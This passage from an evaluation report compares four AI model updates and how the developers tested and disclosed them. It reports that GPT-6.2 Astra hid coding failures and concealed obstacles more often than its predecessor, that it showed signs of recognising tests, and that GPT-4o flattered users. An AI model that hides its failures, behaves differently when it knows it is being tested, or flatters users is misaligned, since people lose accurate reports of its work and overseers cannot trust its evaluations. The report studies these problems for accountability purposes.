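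The severity of the problem outside Codex is less clear. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report in The New Stack that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but doesn't state which model it was compared with. A doubling from 1% to 2% would matter much less than one from 20% to 40%. The tests may also understate the problem, because a model that recognises a test may be more careful during it. Astra showed more signs than before of recognising tests, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

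There was also some confusion about versions. Early testers complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped before finishing tasks. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports OpenAI's reply that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, their complaints were partly about a model the public never received. The same would apply to any favourable test of an earlier version.

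### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

The two later cases provide some mixed evidence about the promises OpenAI made after the GPT-4o incident. Most of it concerns what the company published rather than how it made decisions.

OpenAI expanded its launch tests. The tests for mental health and emotional reliance cover concerns close to those the incident raised, and they were in use before GPT-6.2. The October addendum has no score for sycophancy itself, though OpenAI may have run such a test without publishing the result there.

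Communication about the updates was uneven. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that moved sensitive messages to a different model mid-conversation. After users reacted strongly to the change, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) and said the company had mentioned it before. The October safety results came more than three weeks after the update. For GPT-6.2, by contrast, OpenAI disclosed the omissions on the day of release, as it had promised to do for known limitations.

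The promise to treat behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a launch is the hardest to judge. OpenAI listed deception and unreliability among those problems. It then found that GPT-6.2 concealed obstacles more often than its predecessor on two tests, and released it anyway with a partial remedy. That doesn't break the promise, since a company can consider blocking a launch and reasonably decide against it. But outsiders can't tell whether the decision was careful or routine unless the company publishes its reasons or sets a pass mark beforehand. For example, OpenAI could have made the promise checkable with a rule that a new version's rate of concealing obstacles must not exceed the previous version's by more than one percentage point.

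### The four cases side by side

| Question | Fibresolve 2 | GPT-4o, April 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What started it? | A chance to improve the model | Routine improvement | Known poor answers to people in distress | A new release, then test results that showed omissions |
| What was written beforehand? | Permitted changes, test method and pass marks, cleared by FDA | A general launch process, with no sycophancy test | Guides to good and bad answers, but no published pass mark | Tests for hidden obstacles, but no published pass mark |
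| What did the developer test? | Both versions on the same 300 patients | Automated scores, expert impressions and a live trial | Automated scores, live conversations and clinicians' ratings | Alignment tests, and the effect of new instructions in Codex |
| What did it publish? | A paper with full results | Little at first, then a detailed account of the failure | Results for both versions, 24 days after release | The problem and the remedy, on the day of release |
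| What happened next? | Use in hospitals unclear | Rollback within days | New tests became standard | Too early to tell |

None of the four updates was a scheduled retraining, and only the October repair was clearly a reactive fine-tune, so the cases can't show which kind of update is safer. Only Fibresolve had pass marks that a regulator had seen in advance, but its task was also by far the easiest to test, with one yes-or-no answer per patient. A pass mark for sycophancy might have stopped the GPT-4o update, but only if somebody had thought to include one.

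Case reports also overrepresent dramatic updates. The monthly retrain that works as expected is probably the most common kind of update and the least likely to be reported. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 updates do harm. If 8 of the harmful updates and 5 of the 90 harmless ones become public, then 8 of the 13 public cases (62%) involve harm, although the true rate is 10%. Case reports can also understate harm, because companies have good reason to publish successful updates, as IMVARIA did, and a slow decline that no user notices may never be reported.

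Nearly all the detail in these cases comes from the developers. Users could see that GPT-4o had started flattering them, but only OpenAI could report that its expert testers had been uneasy, and nobody outside the company can check whether the thumbs-up signal caused the flattery. Admissions that embarrass the company, such as having overruled those testers, are more believable than its estimates of improvement. Fibresolve is the only one of the four cases with a substantial record from a regulator, and that record contradicts its developer's paper on when FDA approved the plan.
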